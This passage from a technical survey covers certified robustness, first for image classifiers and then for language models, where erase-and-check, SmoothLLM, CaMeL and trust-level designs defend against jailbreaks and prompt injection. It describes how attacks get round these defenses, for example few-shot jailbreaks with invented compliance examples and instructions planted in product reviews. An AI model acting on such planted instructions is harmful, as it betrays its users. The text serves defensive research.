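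In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid noise by building a network whose score can change by at most $K$ times the $\ell_2$ size of a change to the image. If the sign of a score $f(x)$ decides between two classes, altering the image by less than $|f(x)|/K$ can't change the answer. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid $K$, but usually one far too large to be useful. Hu and colleagues keep $K$ small with layers that preserve distances. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, that computing the certificate takes only one run of the network.

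The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Runs per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | – | 33% | 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | – | 22.4% | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their figures could be off by about nine points. They also ran the earlier method with the same classifier, fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, and it reached 68% at a radius of 0.5. Chance could explain the six-point difference.

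Hu and colleagues criticize smoothing because it needs thousands of runs per image and can issue a false certificate, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%. Their own certificates are exact, but the network in the table classifies only 41.0% of clean images correctly. It has 2 billion parameters, and larger networks were more accurate. Their method moves the computation from inference to training, so proven robustness doesn't have to come from inference compute.

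Other work tries to make smoothing need less computation by weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the copies with a quick test calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the procedure took 51 runs instead of 2,000 and approved 56% of images instead of 70%. The test is guaranteed to approve a changed prediction for at most 5% of inputs on average. This guarantee holds whatever the perturbation, but only for images drawn at random, so an attacker who can choose which image to perturb may look for ones on which the test fails.

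### A true certificate for a wrong answer

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) attacked certified classifiers with the Shadow Attack. The attack doesn't contradict the proofs because it changes an image by more than the certified radius, while keeping the change hard to notice. It penalizes perturbations that vary sharply between neighboring pixels, shift the overall color or treat the three color channels differently, but doesn't limit their norm. The result can look like a soft change in lighting.

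The attack is also designed to move the image far inside the wrong class's region. It averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image so that nearly all of them get the same wrong label. The defender then finds a decisive vote and issues a certificate for that label.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones, so the wrong answers looked more secure than the correct ones. On ImageNet, the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level, and attacked images had smaller radii at higher levels, for instance 0.38 compared with 0.61 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii for attacked images.

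All of these certificates were correct. Each one guaranteed that nearby images would get the same label, but not that the label was right. A user who trusts an answer because its radius is large is relying on something nobody has proved.

### Certificates for prompts

A certificate for a language model also needs a stated set of attacks. The simplest choice is a limit on how many tokens the attacker may add to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a method called erase-and-check. Against a suffix of up to $d$ tokens, it works as follows:

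1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the defense catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the general rule that a defender certifying against insertions has to search over deletions.

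With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified that the method detects about 92% of harmful prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, using 21 checks per prompt. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long including the attacker's tokens, the method needs about 1,800 checks if the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and more than $10^{20}$ if the attacker may scatter those tokens.

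More checks also cause more false alarms, because a harmless question can look harmful when part of it is erased. For example, "How do I kill a process on Linux?" can become "How do I kill". The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request in words that the filter misses, as Zaremba and colleagues' AI attacker did.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) resembles randomized smoothing more closely. It randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of the prompt, collects the model's answers, and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. Suffixes found by the gradient attack GCG are often meaningless strings that stop working when a few characters change, and SmoothLLM reduced their success rate to below 1% on several models.

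Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker's prompt stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for every perturbation within the radius. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests, choosing the examples by random search. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, even with SmoothLLM in place. The examples remain readable when some of their letters change, so there was no reason to expect the attack to fail the way a GCG suffix does.

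### Guarantees from the design of the system

Developers can also prove properties of the software around a model without proving anything about the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents with a system called CaMeL. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools to call and in what order. A second model extracts information from web pages and emails but can't call tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security policies before each tool call.

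Text on a web page therefore can't add a step to the program, however persuasive it is. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the policies, and a carelessly written one may permit a harmful tool call.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a similar separation and states exactly what it proves. Every input has a trust level that depends only on how it arrived. From highest to lowest, the levels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web pages or tool results. Anything computed from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels. A small program outside the model takes the task from the most trusted source and permits an action only if the inputs that control that action are trusted enough.

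There are finitely many trust levels, so Shkolnikov could check every case to prove that untrusted input can't change the task or authorize an action. The proof holds even if the attacker fully controls the model, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't control the program, the part that carries out actions, or whoever assigns the trust levels.

The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. To protect that output, Shkolnikov has the model rewrite untrusted text as plain statements of fact. Ordinary code then labels each block with its trust level before the model writes its answer. On an open model, Gemma 4 26B, these steps raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Under adaptive attack the share was 87%, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

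Both designs leave this gap. If a user asks an agent to summarize some product reviews and email the summary to a colleague, a planted instruction can't make the agent send a second email to the attacker, but it may still make the summary false. The guarantee doesn't depend on how long the model reasons, so longer reasoning can help only with what the proof doesn't cover.

### Why a chain of thought has no certificate

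No comparable proof shows that reasoning for longer makes a model harder to attack. The first obstacle is the lack of an agreed set of attacks for such a proof to cover. Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in pixels, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a jailbreak may replace every word of a request without changing its purpose.

A defender could fix a set anyway and apply smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows $f$ to be any function, even a random one, so $f$ could be an entire reasoning model whose output a judge labels "complied" or "refused". Text needs a different kind of noise, such as hiding each word with probability $q$. If the attacker replaces $r$ words, all of them are hidden with probability $q^r$, in which case the replacement has no effect. Even if the model always refused the original request, the proof would hold only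 while $q^r$ is above one half. With $q = 0.9$, the proof covers up to six replaced words, but few requests are understandable with 90% of their words hidden.

A single decision would also take 5 million tokens, assuming 1,000 copies with 5,000 tokens of reasoning each. The guarantee would come from the noise and the vote. Longer reasoning would strengthen the guarantee only if it made the model's decisions on the damaged prompts more consistent.

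Without noise, the defender would need a limit on how much the model's output can change when the prompt changes, like the constant $K$ in LipNeXt. A chain of thought makes such a limit very weak, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose someone could prove that an attack has a probability of at most 0.001 of changing any single token if the earlier tokens are unchanged. This would guarantee that a chain of $L$ tokens stays the same with a probability of at least $0.999^L$, which is about 90% for 100 tokens but less than 1% for 5,000.

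The answer may stay the same even if the chain changes, so this calculation doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less robust. But the provable limit weakens with every token, and nobody has proved even the starting figure of 0.001 for a real model and a realistic set of attacks.
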